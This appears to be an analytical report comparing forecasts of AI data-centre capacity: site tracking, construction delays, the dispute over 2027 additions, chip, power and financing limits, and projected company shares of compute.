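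Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's campus in Memphis, shows how a capacity projection can depend on equipment that has yet to arrive. In August 2026 Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the site's IT power at 946 MW and projected 1,531 MW by late February 2027. Epoch AI expected the site to have enough generating equipment for that, but enough permanent cooling for only about 1,390 MW, so the projection assumed that SpaceXAI would add mobile coolers. By late November Epoch AI had raised its estimate of current capacity by 300 MW to 1,246 MW, which was about half of the projected increase.

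### What the datasets cover

In late November 2026, Epoch AI's dataset covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW of facility power. Epoch AI estimates that these sites contain 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. If the sites also used 46% of the IT power for AI worldwide, the global total would be about 34 GW, with a range of 20 to 52 GW. The dataset includes a planned site only once construction has begun and the site has a significant chance of completion, so it covers at most the next two or three years. It also omits many sites below 100 MW.

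The 93 AI sites that the IEA tracks by satellite form a group of similar size. Tom's Hardware reported that they grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years. The remaining 33 GW of their planned 50 GW has no common completion date, so it is not a forecast for any one year. The speed of the growth is also uncertain. In the spring of 2026, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* said capacity had "more than tripled" over 18 months. Both figures can be right only if capacity grew extraordinarily fast over the summer, or if the IEA changed which sites it counts or how it infers their capacity. The second explanation seems more likely.

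SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, follows far more buildings. Its *Datacenter Industry Model* covers more than 6,000 facilities and 200 companies, with forecasts to 2032. For each building, the firm looks first for land records and permits, then for cleared ground, a roof and cooling equipment, a grid connection, and finally chips. It also estimates which customer uses the capacity, including how many megawatts OpenAI and Anthropic devote to training and inference in individual buildings.

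SemiAnalysis sells this model to hyperscalers, equipment makers and investors. The model is not public, whereas Epoch AI's methodology is, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. Outsiders can therefore check Epoch AI's reasoning about a building but must take most of SemiAnalysis's on trust. The two also disagree about individual sites. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch AI expected Amazon's Indiana campus to be the first to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

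Synergy Research Group counts 915 future hyperscale facilities, according to TechRadar's *The US is now home to 15 of the world's 20 biggest*. The count covers everything from sites still in planning to finished buildings awaiting equipment, and it includes ordinary cloud computing. Facilities range from small additions to vast new campuses, so converting the count into gigawatts requires knowing their sizes.

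### Discounting for delay and cancellation

Developers announce far more capacity than they build, because announcing a project costs little. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 GW of new connections, mostly for data centres, although the state's demand has never exceeded about 85 GW. Fermi America, for example, had announced a 17 GW site in Amarillo, Texas, but in April the site had no tenant or buildings, according to Energy Central.

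Forecasters discount these plans in different ways. Epoch AI leaves out sites where construction has not begun. In *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026), TechInsights expects a little over 100 GW of additions in five years, compared with the more than 200 GW that developers have announced worldwide. According to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros's *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (2026), SemiAnalysis treats a project as serious once it has at least two of three things: control of the land, a definite source of power, and approved permits. It moves most early-stage projects to 2028 or later and leaves the least likely out of its timelines.

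Serious projects also run late. Nebius, a neocloud, was due to have 100 MW at a New Jersey campus by the end of 2025, but about 25 MW was running in mid-December. The developer had planned to finish the first 50 MW in four months, but suppliers delivered late and the cooling and electrical work took far longer than the shell. SemiAnalysis estimates the first 50 MW took 10 or 11 months, which is still fast by the industry's standards.

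An Oracle campus in New Mexico has a much longer delay. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027. It first planned to power the site with two gas-fired plants, each designed to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State regulators found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. Oracle withdrew the turbines in April and chose fuel cells instead. Fuel cells also need gas, and the only planned pipeline had no approved route. The state had refused to let it cross public land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. SemiAnalysis now expects first power in 2029.

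The data firm Sightline Climate found that 5 GW of capacity planned for 2026 was under construction, and that developers had announced up to 11 GW more but showed no sign of building it, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). More than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 had been late. Outright cancellation was rare, with nine cases in Sightline's database.

SynMax, which analyses satellite images, judged that about 40% of US sites due in 2026 were at risk of missing their dates by more than three months (Tom's Hardware, *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*). In a white paper, the University of Oxford's Smith School and Marex, a financial services company, estimated that 35 to 50% of planned AI data centres were behind schedule (Oxford Smith School, *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule*, 2026).

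Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that Sightline mainly tracks large, publicly announced projects, which are the most likely to slip. They count more than 5 GW under construction at just two hyperscalers. The IEA's figures partly support this objection. Sightline found that nearly 6 GW of data centres opened in 2025, but the 93 AI sites in the IEA's data alone added an average of about 7.5 GW a year between 2024 and 2026.

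SemiAnalysis's evidence for its own accuracy is less convincing. Over six months, its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build themselves and by under 5% for buildings that developers lease out. This stability doesn't show that the forecast is accurate. The firm also presents its prediction that CoreWeave would reach 1.7 GW by the end of 2026 as a success, but it made that claim in June, before the outcome was known, and the figure matched CoreWeave's own guidance.

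Most of these groups have commercial interests. SynMax markets its delay data to investors, as its *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) shows, and Marex, which funds the Oxford research programme, serves traders in energy and metals. The groups' percentages may still be compatible with SemiAnalysis's small revisions, because many announced projects can miss their dates without changing a forecast that was never based on those dates.

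### The dispute over 2027

*Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, October 2026) sets out SemiAnalysis's case for a sharp acceleration in capacity additions. Brad Gerstner, an investor at Altimeter, had shown SemiAnalysis's forecast of 43 GW of additions in 2027 on a podcast and called it too aggressive, saying he expected about 25 GW. The article itself uses 50 GW. It attributes Gerstner's number to a "hunch", but that is his opponents' account of his reasoning.

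SemiAnalysis's strongest evidence is images of 40 campuses that should deliver more than 24 GW in 2027. At most of them, construction is more than half finished and the outdoor cooling and electrical equipment is in place. At Abilene, Building 4 had about 80% of its chillers in mid-January and opened around late May. Building 6 had none in late March and was running by 10 September. Campuses that already had cooling equipment in October 2026 could therefore fall several months behind schedule and still open in 2027.

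Those 40 campuses would supply nearly all of Gerstner's 25 GW. For his figure to be right, many of them would have to be delayed until 2028, or the several hundred other sites that SemiAnalysis places in advanced construction would have to add almost nothing. For SemiAnalysis's figure to be right, those other sites would have to add another 19 to 26 GW. If there are 200 of them, that is an average of 95 to 130 MW each, about the size of one Abilene building. This is plausible, but only subscribers can inspect the list of sites.

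Leases are SemiAnalysis's other main evidence. Ontiveros and colleagues count slightly under $1 trillion of binding data-centre leases signed in 2026, although the article's subtitle gives $1.3 trillion. A binding lease means that a tenant has committed money, which rules out announcements with no tenant, but the building may still open late. Many leases signed in 2026 may also be for buildings due in 2028 or later.

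Evidence from the spring was less favourable to SemiAnalysis. SynMax found that 60% of projects due in 2027 had not begun construction, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. Briefly's *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open* reports that 6.3 GW of the 21.5 GW announced for 2027 was under construction in the United States. These counts cover fewer sites than SemiAnalysis's and are half a year older. Axios describes build times of 12 to 18 months as typical, so a project that broke ground in the summer of 2026 could still open before the end of 2027.

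Widespread delays would also reduce the 2027 total by less than the percentages suggest, because projects that slip out of 2026 would open in 2027. Suppose developers schedule 20 GW for 2026 and 50 GW for 2027, spread evenly over each year. If every project is three months late, 2027 loses 12.5 GW to 2028 but gains 5 GW from 2026, so 42.5 GW opens. Every project would have to be ten months late for the total to fall to 25 GW. The loss is greater if most openings are scheduled for late in the year. SemiAnalysis says its forecast already allows for the delays it expects.

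The IEA's outlook is closer to Gerstner's number. The IEA expects about 120 GW of new data-centre capacity of all kinds by the end of the decade, an average of about 28 GW a year. If 50 GW of that opened in 2027, additions would have to fall to an average of about 21 GW a year for the rest of the period. The IEA says shortages of chips and power equipment moderate its outlook, so the two forecasts differ in their assumptions about supply as well as in the sites they count. SemiAnalysis also measures IT power, so the gap is wider still if the IEA's figure includes cooling and other overheads.

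On this evidence 25 GW looks low, because a small fraction of the known sites could nearly supply it. Reaching 50 GW would take an unusually good year for construction, and the IEA's outlook would have to be much too cautious. The two sides may also be counting different things, since Gerstner may have meant AI capacity in use, whereas SemiAnalysis counts buildings that are ready for chips. The difference matters because Ontiveros and colleagues themselves expect that memory and processors could run short in 2027 and 2028.

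Satellite images could largely settle the matter before the end of 2027. Building 6 at Abilene went from no chillers to full operation in under six months. At that pace, nearly every building that opens in 2027 should have some cooling equipment by August. If images then show equipment for well over 40 GW of new IT power, counting buildings that opened earlier in the year, SemiAnalysis's forecast will be achievable. If they show less than 30 GW, Gerstner will have been closer. Grid connections and company reports in early 2028 would show how many of those buildings were running.

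## How chips, power and money limit total capacity

Construction sites show capacity only two or three years ahead. For later years, forecasters estimate how many chips and how much electricity and money will be available. The scarcest of these limits the total. Suppose that in one year manufacturers make enough chips to fill 40 GW of data centres, builders have power for 30 GW, and investors will pay for 50 GW. Only 30 GW comes into use, and the chips for the other 10 GW stay in storage. The limits also affect one another, because a company with spare money can pay more for a faster source of power.

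### The chip-production model

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which Romeo Dean wrote in April 2025 as background to a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that each year chips will do 1.35 times as much calculation per unit of silicon area and factories will produce 1.65 times as much area. Together, these rates multiply world compute by 2.23 a year, which Dean rounds to 2.25. At that rate, world compute would grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to about 100 million by the end of 2027.

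The yearly factor of 1.35 for chip speed per unit of area continues a historical trend, and Dean checked it against Nvidia's plans. He expected Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, to be six times as fast as the H100 with 2.4 times the silicon. That is 2.5 times the speed per unit of area after three years, or about 1.35 times a year.

| AI 2027's projection | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
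| Speed per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chip area made (million H100-sized chips) | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Computing capacity made (million H100e) | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Total at year-end (million H100e) | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Power needed at year-end (GW) | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |

The third row is roughly the product of the first two. In 2027, for example, 25 million chips at 2.4 times the H100's speed provide 60 million H100e. That year's output is more than half of the world total, so a company's share at the end of 2027 would depend more on what it bought that year than on all its earlier purchases.

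The model depends only slightly on the scenario it accompanies. Dean's efficiency figure for 2027 is 2.4, which assumes that AI companies design specialised chips with the help of their own AI. Without those chips, the figure would be 2.2, and projected output for the year would fall to 55 million H100e.

Dean's projection of 18 million H100e for 2025 was close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million, but Epoch AI estimates that those chips need about 30 GW, twice what Dean projected. Dean assumed that new chips would need only 750 watts per H100e in 2025, including cooling, whereas OpenAI's fleet drew about 1,100 watts per H100e before cooling. His projection of 62 GW for 2027 is therefore probably too low for 100 million H100e.

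### Packaging, memory and lithography

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced processors, mounts the two side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's version is called CoWoS. The three makers of HBM are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

AI 2027 derives its 1.65 from packaging and HBM, which it expected to be the scarcest inputs through 2027. Capacity for both had grown about 2.5-fold in 2024, but the manufacturers expected only about 1.6-fold growth a year afterwards. Dean assumed that capacity would double each year, then divided by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make. He expected TSMC to have plenty of capacity for the processors until the end of 2027. After that, a shortage of processor wafers, the silicon discs from which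 factories cut chips, would slow production growth to about 1.25-fold a year. With unchanged efficiency gains, total output in H100e would then grow about 1.7-fold a year.

Data for 2025 support this order. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM, measured by value, but only about 12% of its advanced processor output. It identified packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. It also found that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% to 63% over 2024 and 2025, while packaging's fell from 19% to 15%. This may mean that memory had become scarcer, but newer chips also carry more of it.

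More memory will be slow to arrive. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from early 2026, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel explains that memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories. A new factory takes about two years, so he expects no large addition before late 2027 or 2028. Memory makers can switch production from memory for phones and laptops to HBM for AI chips, but each bit of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area as ordinary memory. Using ordinary memory in AI chips would not help much, because the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. One HBM stack in a Rubin chip transfers about 2.5 terabytes per second, while ordinary memory along the same length of chip edge transfers about 0.13 at most.

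Processors also became scarce sooner than Dean expected. According to Patel, Google asked TSMC for more capacity in late 2025 and learned that it could have perhaps 5 to 10% more in 2026. AI accounted for only 12% of advanced processors in 2025, but it had little room to expand because makers of phones, computers and ordinary servers had already claimed most of the rest.

Patel expects lithography to become the tightest limit by 2028 or 2029. Factories print the finest patterns on a chip with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines. It builds about 70 a year and may reach a little over 100 by 2030. Its suppliers make the lenses and other parts in small numbers with highly specialised staff, so they can't expand quickly.

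To convert machines into gigawatts, Patel starts with the wafers needed for 1 GW of Rubin chips. The main processors take 55,000 wafers, each of which passes through an EUV machine 20 times, for 1.1 million passes. Other processors and 170,000 wafers of memory bring the total to about 2 million. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 passes a year

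Two million passes therefore occupy about 3.4 machines for a year, which Patel rounds to 3.5. He expects about 700 machines to exist by 2030. If they made only AI chips, they could make enough each year for 200 GW of data-centre capacity.

### The ceiling for 2031

Europe 2031 uses Patel's estimate to test its own forecast of about 370 GW of AI capacity worldwide by 2031. It calculates that the world's EUV machines could produce 780 to 870 GW of AI chips between 2026 and 2031. A fleet that grows evenly from 300 to 700 machines over six years gives a result within this range, since it provides 3,000 machine-years, or 857 GW at 3.5 machines per gigawatt. If half of the machines' capacity went to AI, they would produce 390 to 430 GW.

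The forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, which previously expected 435 GW by 2030. According to an earlier draft of Europe 2031's page, the group has since lowered its forecast to 300 GW by 2030, and an S-shaped curve extends this to 373 GW in 2031. Annual growth slows from about 2.2-fold today to 1.25-fold.

About 30 GW already existed at the start of 2026, so the forecast needs about 340 GW of new chips, or 39 to 44% of the machines' output. The true share may be lower, because Patel counts IT power and the 30 GW is facility power. If facilities need 25% more power than their computing equipment, 340 GW becomes 272 GW of IT power, about a third of the machines' output. Patel also ignores improvements in the machines' speed. However, machine time used for phone chips in 2026 cannot be recovered, so if AI's share is low in the early years, it would have to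 be higher later. Lithography alone does not rule out 370 GW, but this calculation does not cover whether packaging, memory and electricity will keep up.

### Grid queues and on-site generation

To connect a large data centre to the grid, a developer applies to the local utility or grid operator, which studies whether its lines and power stations can carry the extra load. It may then have to build new lines or substations, while other applicants wait for the same studies and equipment. *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper by the Columbia University economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026, March draft), says that securing grid capacity, transmission and permits can take several years. Patel has seen Amazon build a data centre in as little as eight months, so a finished building can stand without power for years.

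Many developers avoid the queue by generating electricity on site, which the industry calls "behind the meter". Patel expects this to supply about half of the capacity added by the end of the decade. The most efficient gas plants use turbines from three manufacturers, which can make about 60 GW a year for all their customers. In 2026 Google was paying deposits on these turbines for delivery in 2028 and 2029, a wait of two to three years. Developers can instead use smaller turbines, ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. Patel counts 16 manufacturers of gas-fired equipment alone.

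These alternatives often cost more, but electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. Patel estimates that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and that doubling the price of power would raise this to about $1.50. A company that expects to earn much more than $1.50 an hour from each chip will pay extra to start sooner. Paying more does not remove every delay, because on-site gas plants still need pipelines and air permits. Disputes over both have held up Oracle's New Mexico campus.

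The grid also has capacity it rarely uses, because utilities build enough to meet demand in the hottest hours of the year. Patel argues that if batteries or standby plants covered those hours, data centres could use another 20% of the US grid, or roughly 200 GW, though he admits the regulatory changes would be difficult. Labour is another constraint. The Abilene campus had about 5,000 workers at its peak for 1.2 GW, and at that rate 100 GW would take more than 400,000. The United States has about 800,000 electricians, although not all the workers would need to be electricians. Patel expects builders to need fewer workers by assembling more of each data centre in factories.

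Patel concludes that power will not be the main limit. The IEA is more cautious and expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030. The AI Futures Project's 300 GW would be a tenfold increase in capacity over about the same period. Idle chips could explain only part of a gap that large, so the two forecasts must assume very different supplies of chips and power. Patel's argument about cost convincingly shows that companies will pay for power, but it doesn't show that suppliers can deliver it on time. His evidence for delivery is hundreds of gigawatts of equipment orders in SemiAnalysis's private data, and buyers can cancel or delay orders.

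### What a gigawatt costs

The September 2026 draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper estimates that a campus drawing 200 MW in total costs $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt. IT equipment accounts for $5.6 billion, the building for $2.2 billion and power infrastructure for $0.4 billion.

That gigawatt includes cooling and other overheads. At the PUE of 1.2 that Van Nieuwerburgh uses, the cost is about $49 billion per gigawatt of IT power, close to Patel's rough figure of $50 billion. Epoch AI's $38 billion estimate is lower mainly because it includes about $8 billion less for servers and networks.

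Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the United States will complete 183 GW by 2032, at a cost of about $7.5 trillion, or $41 billion per gigawatt. He puts total investment from 2025 to 2032 at $10.3 trillion, which includes spending on another 118 GW due after 2032. The total averages 3.6% of GDP a year. US railway investment averaged about 2.4% between 1865 and 1890, according to the March draft. That draft similarly projected up to 200 GW, based on announced and planned projects. Since developers announce far more than they build, 183 GW may be too high.

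The five largest spenders, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, put about $97 billion into capital projects in 2020. By 2025 their combined capital expenditure had more than quadrupled, to over $400 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, to surpass the cash their businesses generate. Even if they spent it all on new AI campuses, $800 billion would pay for only about 20 GW, and they need outside financing to build faster.

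### Separating users, owners and losses

Morgan Stanley estimated that outside investors would provide more than half of the $2.9 trillion needed for hyperscalers' extra computing between 2025 and 2028, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes a common arrangement in which investors and a hyperscaler set up a separate company, often a joint venture or a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), solely to carry out one project. The hyperscaler usually keeps a minority stake and signs long leases. The new company borrows against the rent, and the hyperscaler may guarantee part of the debt.

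Meta's Hyperion campus, planned at about 2 GW, shows how this can separate use from ownership. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that Meta sold 80% of the project to Blue Owl, a private investment firm, for about $2.5 billion. The joint venture then borrowed $27 billion. Meta will be the only tenant, with five consecutive four-year leases from 2029 to 2049, and it can leave at the end of any of them. If it leaves, the joint venture sells the vacated part of the campus, and Meta pays any shortfall below an agreed minimum price.

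The project costs about $30 billion in total, or $15 billion per gigawatt, which is close to Van Nieuwerburgh's figure for buildings and power without chips. Meta is therefore probably buying the chips itself. In that case, investors own most of the campus, but Meta still counts as the owner of the campus's computing capacity. The guarantee also leaves Meta with much of the risk that the campus will lose value.

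The arrangement costs Meta more than borrowing directly. The joint venture pays 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid. The difference adds more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. In return, Meta keeps the debt off its balance sheet. US accounting rules also let it leave out the later leases and the guarantee, although it must either renew or honour the guarantee. The rating agency Moody's found that hyperscalers had $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion did not appear on their balance sheets.

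Investors have also financed chips this way. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes an SPV that is borrowing up to $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Senior lenders provide $30 billion and have first claim on repayment. Broadcom, which sells the chips, has agreed to cover up to a reported $29 billion of the senior lenders' losses. Junior lenders provide the other $4.5 billion without that protection and receive 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the senior debt.

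If Anthropic stopped paying while the whole $34.5 billion was outstanding, and the chips sold for $10 billion, the senior lenders would receive that $10 billion plus $20 billion from Broadcom. The junior lenders would lose everything they were still owed. Broadcom could take over the lease instead of arranging a sale. Counting by legal owner would assign these TPUs to the SPV, even though Anthropic decides what they compute.

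The buildings are financed separately. Companies set up for five sites have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of IT capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the sites and supply them to Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner, Google can take over Fluidstack's lease. If Anthropic ran out of money, its chips could therefore come under Broadcom's control and some of its data-centre space under Google's.

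Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier developers, because Anthropic announced this programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders in this case were willing to finance a young company's chips, but mostly with a richer company's guarantee. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW this way by the end of 2028. If every gigawatt needed a guarantee of the same size, Broadcom's commitments could reach $580 billion, minus whatever its customers had already repaid. Lenders might doubt that even Broadcom could honour guarantees that large.

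### Which companies gain from each shortage

Chips, power and money could all be tight in 2027. AI 2027 expects factories to make 60 million H100e that year. These would need about 33 GW by its power figures, or about 50 GW of IT power at the GB200's efficiency. Forecasts of new data-centre capacity for the year range from 25 GW to the 50 GW that Ontiveros and colleagues expect. At $49 billion per gigawatt, 33 to 50 GW would cost $1.6 to $2.5 trillion, or two to three times the five hyperscalers' expected capital expenditure in 2026.

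If chips are the scarcest resource, companies that ordered early have the advantage. According to Patel, Nvidia placed large, non-cancellable orders with TSMC before Google and Amazon did, which favours companies that buy from Nvidia. Google agreed to sell about a million TPUs to Anthropic and then found that it needed more for itself. Patel inferred this from supply-chain data, so the explanation of Google's reasons is partly guesswork.

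Early contracts can help tenants as much as owners. OpenAI has rented most of its compute on five-year terms, while Anthropic committed to less and had to look for additional capacity when its revenue rose faster than expected. Patel has seen AI developers agree to pay as much as $2.40 an hour for H100s that cost about $1.40 an hour to provide. A shortage of chips therefore raises costs for latecomers and profits for cloud companies whose older contracts are expiring.

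A shortage of power gives leverage to smaller companies with sites ready to use. Epoch AI points out that a site with a large grid connection, permits and equipment is worth far more to a developer than empty land. TeraWulf, which is developing Lake Mariner, had such a site, and Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in return for Google's guarantee. Large companies can secure power years ahead. In addition to paying deposits on turbines, Google has bought an energy company and a lot of land with access to power.

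If money runs short, the hyperscalers regain the advantage. They have investment-grade credit ratings and large cash flows, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. Hyperscalers that need less compute can also give up leased data centres and move the work to their own, leaving landlords and lenders with the losses. Their guarantees limit this advantage, because a fall in demand for AI would reduce the value of data centres just when tenants wanted to leave. Meta would then have to cover the shortfall under its Hyperion guarantee, and Google and Broadcom might have to pay Anthropic's lenders. Even so, these companies could probably absorb such losses more easily than a developer that must borrow to build its next data centre.

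## Forecasts of who will hold the capacity

Shortages of chips, power and money limit how much capacity the world builds, but a company's share also depends on how fast everyone else is growing. If a company doubles its capacity in a year when the world total triples, it loses a third of its share. A forecast of a share therefore needs one yearly growth factor for the holder and another for the world:

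future share = present share × (holder's growth factor ÷ world growth factor)^years

### Why a rising share must level off

Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI and Anthropic, which together used about 15 to 20% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. If their share was 20% and their compute quadrupled every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled, their share would be multiplied by 4/3 each year. It would reach about 41% after 2.5 years and about 84% after five.

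After six years the formula gives 112%, so these growth rates cannot both last. In Epoch AI's example, they become implausible after just over four years, when the two developers would hold about two-thirds of the world's compute. If the world total then tripled from 100 units to 300 and the developers' compute quadrupled from about 67 units to 267, both would rise by 200. The developers would be taking every new chip in the world, leaving none for Google, Meta, China or anyone else.

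A more realistic version keeps everyone else's growth rate constant. If the two developers' 20% of compute quadruples in a year while the total triples, the other 80% must grow 2.75-fold. At these rates, the two developers would have 39% of the total after 2.5 years and 62% after five. The world total would have to grow 3.4-fold in the fifth year, which would be very expensive. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have most of the available compute, fourfold annual growth would require AI capital expenditure to more than double every year, even with cheaper chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

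The two versions differ little over short periods. For the end of 2028 they give 47% and 43%, so the formula is a reasonable guide for about three years.

### The published forecasts

Few forecasts divide future capacity among named companies, and those that do measure different things. Romeo Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027 gives shares of the world's AI chips by owner and by user. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* (2026) covers data centres of every kind and gives one figure for all hyperscale companies combined. Morgan Stanley's analysts forecast gigawatts for individual companies. *Google, Amazon, Meta i Microsoft mogli bi dodati do 34 GW*, in the Croatian computing magazine Mreža, reports the bank's May 2026 forecasts, and 莊's *大摩看好AI軍備競賽*, on a Taiwanese financial news site, reports those from July. In August, Dylan Patel's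 *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* predicted that Anthropic and OpenAI would control most of the world's usable computing capacity by late 2028.

| Source | Date | Holder | Measure and scope | Horizon | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Owners | H100e, AI chips worldwide | December 2027 | Microsoft, Google and Amazon 18% each; Meta and xAI 9% each |
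| Synergy Research Group | April 2026 | Operators | Capacity of all data centres worldwide | 2031 | Hyperscale companies 67%, up from 48% |
| Morgan Stanley, in Mreža | May 2026 | Mostly owners | GW added by four companies | 2027 | Google about 7; Amazon and Microsoft about 5 each; Meta about 4 |
| Morgan Stanley, in 莊 | July 2026 | Owners and tenants mixed | Total GW of five companies | 2028 | Amazon 35; Google 31.6; Meta 21.2; Microsoft 20.3 |
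| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Users | H100e, AI chips worldwide | December 2027 | OpenAI 20%; Google 16%; xAI 12%; Anthropic 11%; Meta 6% |
| Patel | August 2026 | Users | Usable AI compute worldwide | Late 2028 | OpenAI and Anthropic together more than half |

Structure Research sells a report that would fill a gap in this table. The firm's model sets the total capacity that companies own equal to the total that customers use, so it gives consistent shares for both without counting anything twice. The report costs $9,500, and the firm does not publish the shares. The Europe 2031 forecast is newer than the AI 2027 forecast and builds on it, but divides compute by region instead of by company.

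### Hyperscale companies as a group

Synergy Research Group's forecast covers far more than AI data centres. At the end of 2025, hyperscale companies operated 48% of the world's data-centre capacity. Other companies' own server rooms and data centres held 32%, and colocation sites, where a landlord rents space to many customers, held the other 20%. Hyperscale companies own almost 60% of the capacity they operate and lease the rest, so their share would be about 29% if capacity were counted by who owns the buildings.

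Synergy has published a similar forecast each year, which makes it possible to see how its view has changed.

| Edition | Share at the time | Forecast | Implied share at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators and Colocation Continue to Drive Huge Changes* (2024) | 41% | Over 60% by 2029 | Over 60% |
| Synergy Research Group's *The World's Total Data Center Capacity is Shifting Rapidly to Hyperscale Operators* (2025) | 44% | 61% by 2030 | About 58% |
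| Synergy Research Group, 2026 | 48% | 67% by 2031 | About 61% |

The last column is based on a straight-line rise in the share to the end of the forecast year. The forecast for 2029 has barely changed in three editions. The latest headline figure is six points higher than the 2025 edition's, but about half of that is because the forecast runs a year further ahead. The other half is an upward revision, made after the hyperscale share rose four points in the last three quarters of 2025, compared with the just over two points implied by the 2025 forecast.

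The 67% forecast also assumes that hyperscale growth will slow. Synergy expects hyperscale capacity to double in three years and slightly more than triple by 2031. Its share would then be 67% if all other capacity grew by about 36% over the same period. If hyperscale capacity doubled every three years through 2031 and other capacity still grew by about 36%, the hyperscale share would be 73%. Hyperscale capacity grew faster than that in the year to early 2026, rising 36% in that year alone, according to TechInsights' *US Hyperscalers Now Drive 15 of the World's Top 20 Datacenter Markets*.

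Synergy's hyperscale group includes 21 companies, among them Alibaba, Tencent, Apple and ByteDance. TechInsights, which now owns Synergy, attributes 57% of the group's capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google; Synergy had earlier reported 58%. The three therefore operate about 27% of all data-centre capacity. If their share of the group stayed the same, the group's projected growth alone would raise that figure to 38% by 2031.

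### Morgan Stanley's figures for individual companies

In July 2026 Morgan Stanley expected Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX to have a combined 116.6 GW in 2028, up from about 30 GW in 2025. Subtracting the four companies in the table leaves 8.5 GW for SpaceX. In this forecast, Meta's share of the group's capacity rises the most, from 12% to 18%. Its capacity grows from about 3.5 GW to 21.2 GW, or 1.82-fold a year, compared with 1.57-fold for the group.

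These forecasts can change quickly. In May the bank expected Google to add about 7 GW in 2027, and two months later, according to 莊, it expected 9 GW.

The 116.6 GW probably includes ordinary cloud computing. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, and these five companies did not own all of them. Dividing the bank's figures by a forecast of AI capacity would therefore exaggerate the companies' shares. Amazon is the largest cloud company, so including ordinary servers may be why it ranks above Google here but below Google in Epoch AI's count of AI chips.

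Amazon may also get more gigawatts for its money because its chips are cheaper. Morgan Stanley estimates that a gigawatt costs $20 billion to build with Amazon's Trainium3 chips, $27 billion with Google's latest TPUs and $49 billion with Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. But Amazon's Trainium2 needed 60% more power than Nvidia's GB200 for the same rated speed. If Trainium3 also does less work per watt than Nvidia's newest chips, Amazon's lead in gigawatts could shrink or disappear when capacity is measured in H100e.

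Morgan Stanley's totals also combine capacity that companies own with capacity they rent. The bank expects Meta to build 55% of the capacity it adds in 2026 and 90% of what it adds in 2027, with other companies supplying the rest. Some of those suppliers may be in the same table, since Meta rents from Google. Totals also depend on what counts as finished capacity. ABI Research's *Hyperscaler Data Center Capacity to Surge More Than 6x by 2035* puts current hyperscale capacity at 34 GW counting only what is available, or 45 GW counting everything under a roof.

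By October, Morgan Stanley expected large technology companies and specialist cloud providers to account for 94% of new data-centre capacity in 2026, 64% in 2027 and 57% in 2028, according to The Tribune's *AI race may depend more on access to power, infrastructure*. That decline is hard to reconcile with the bank's warning, in the same research, that a power shortage could squeeze out smaller developers. One possible explanation is that the later totals include many projects that have not yet signed a large tenant. Some of those would later go to the big companies, and others would never open.

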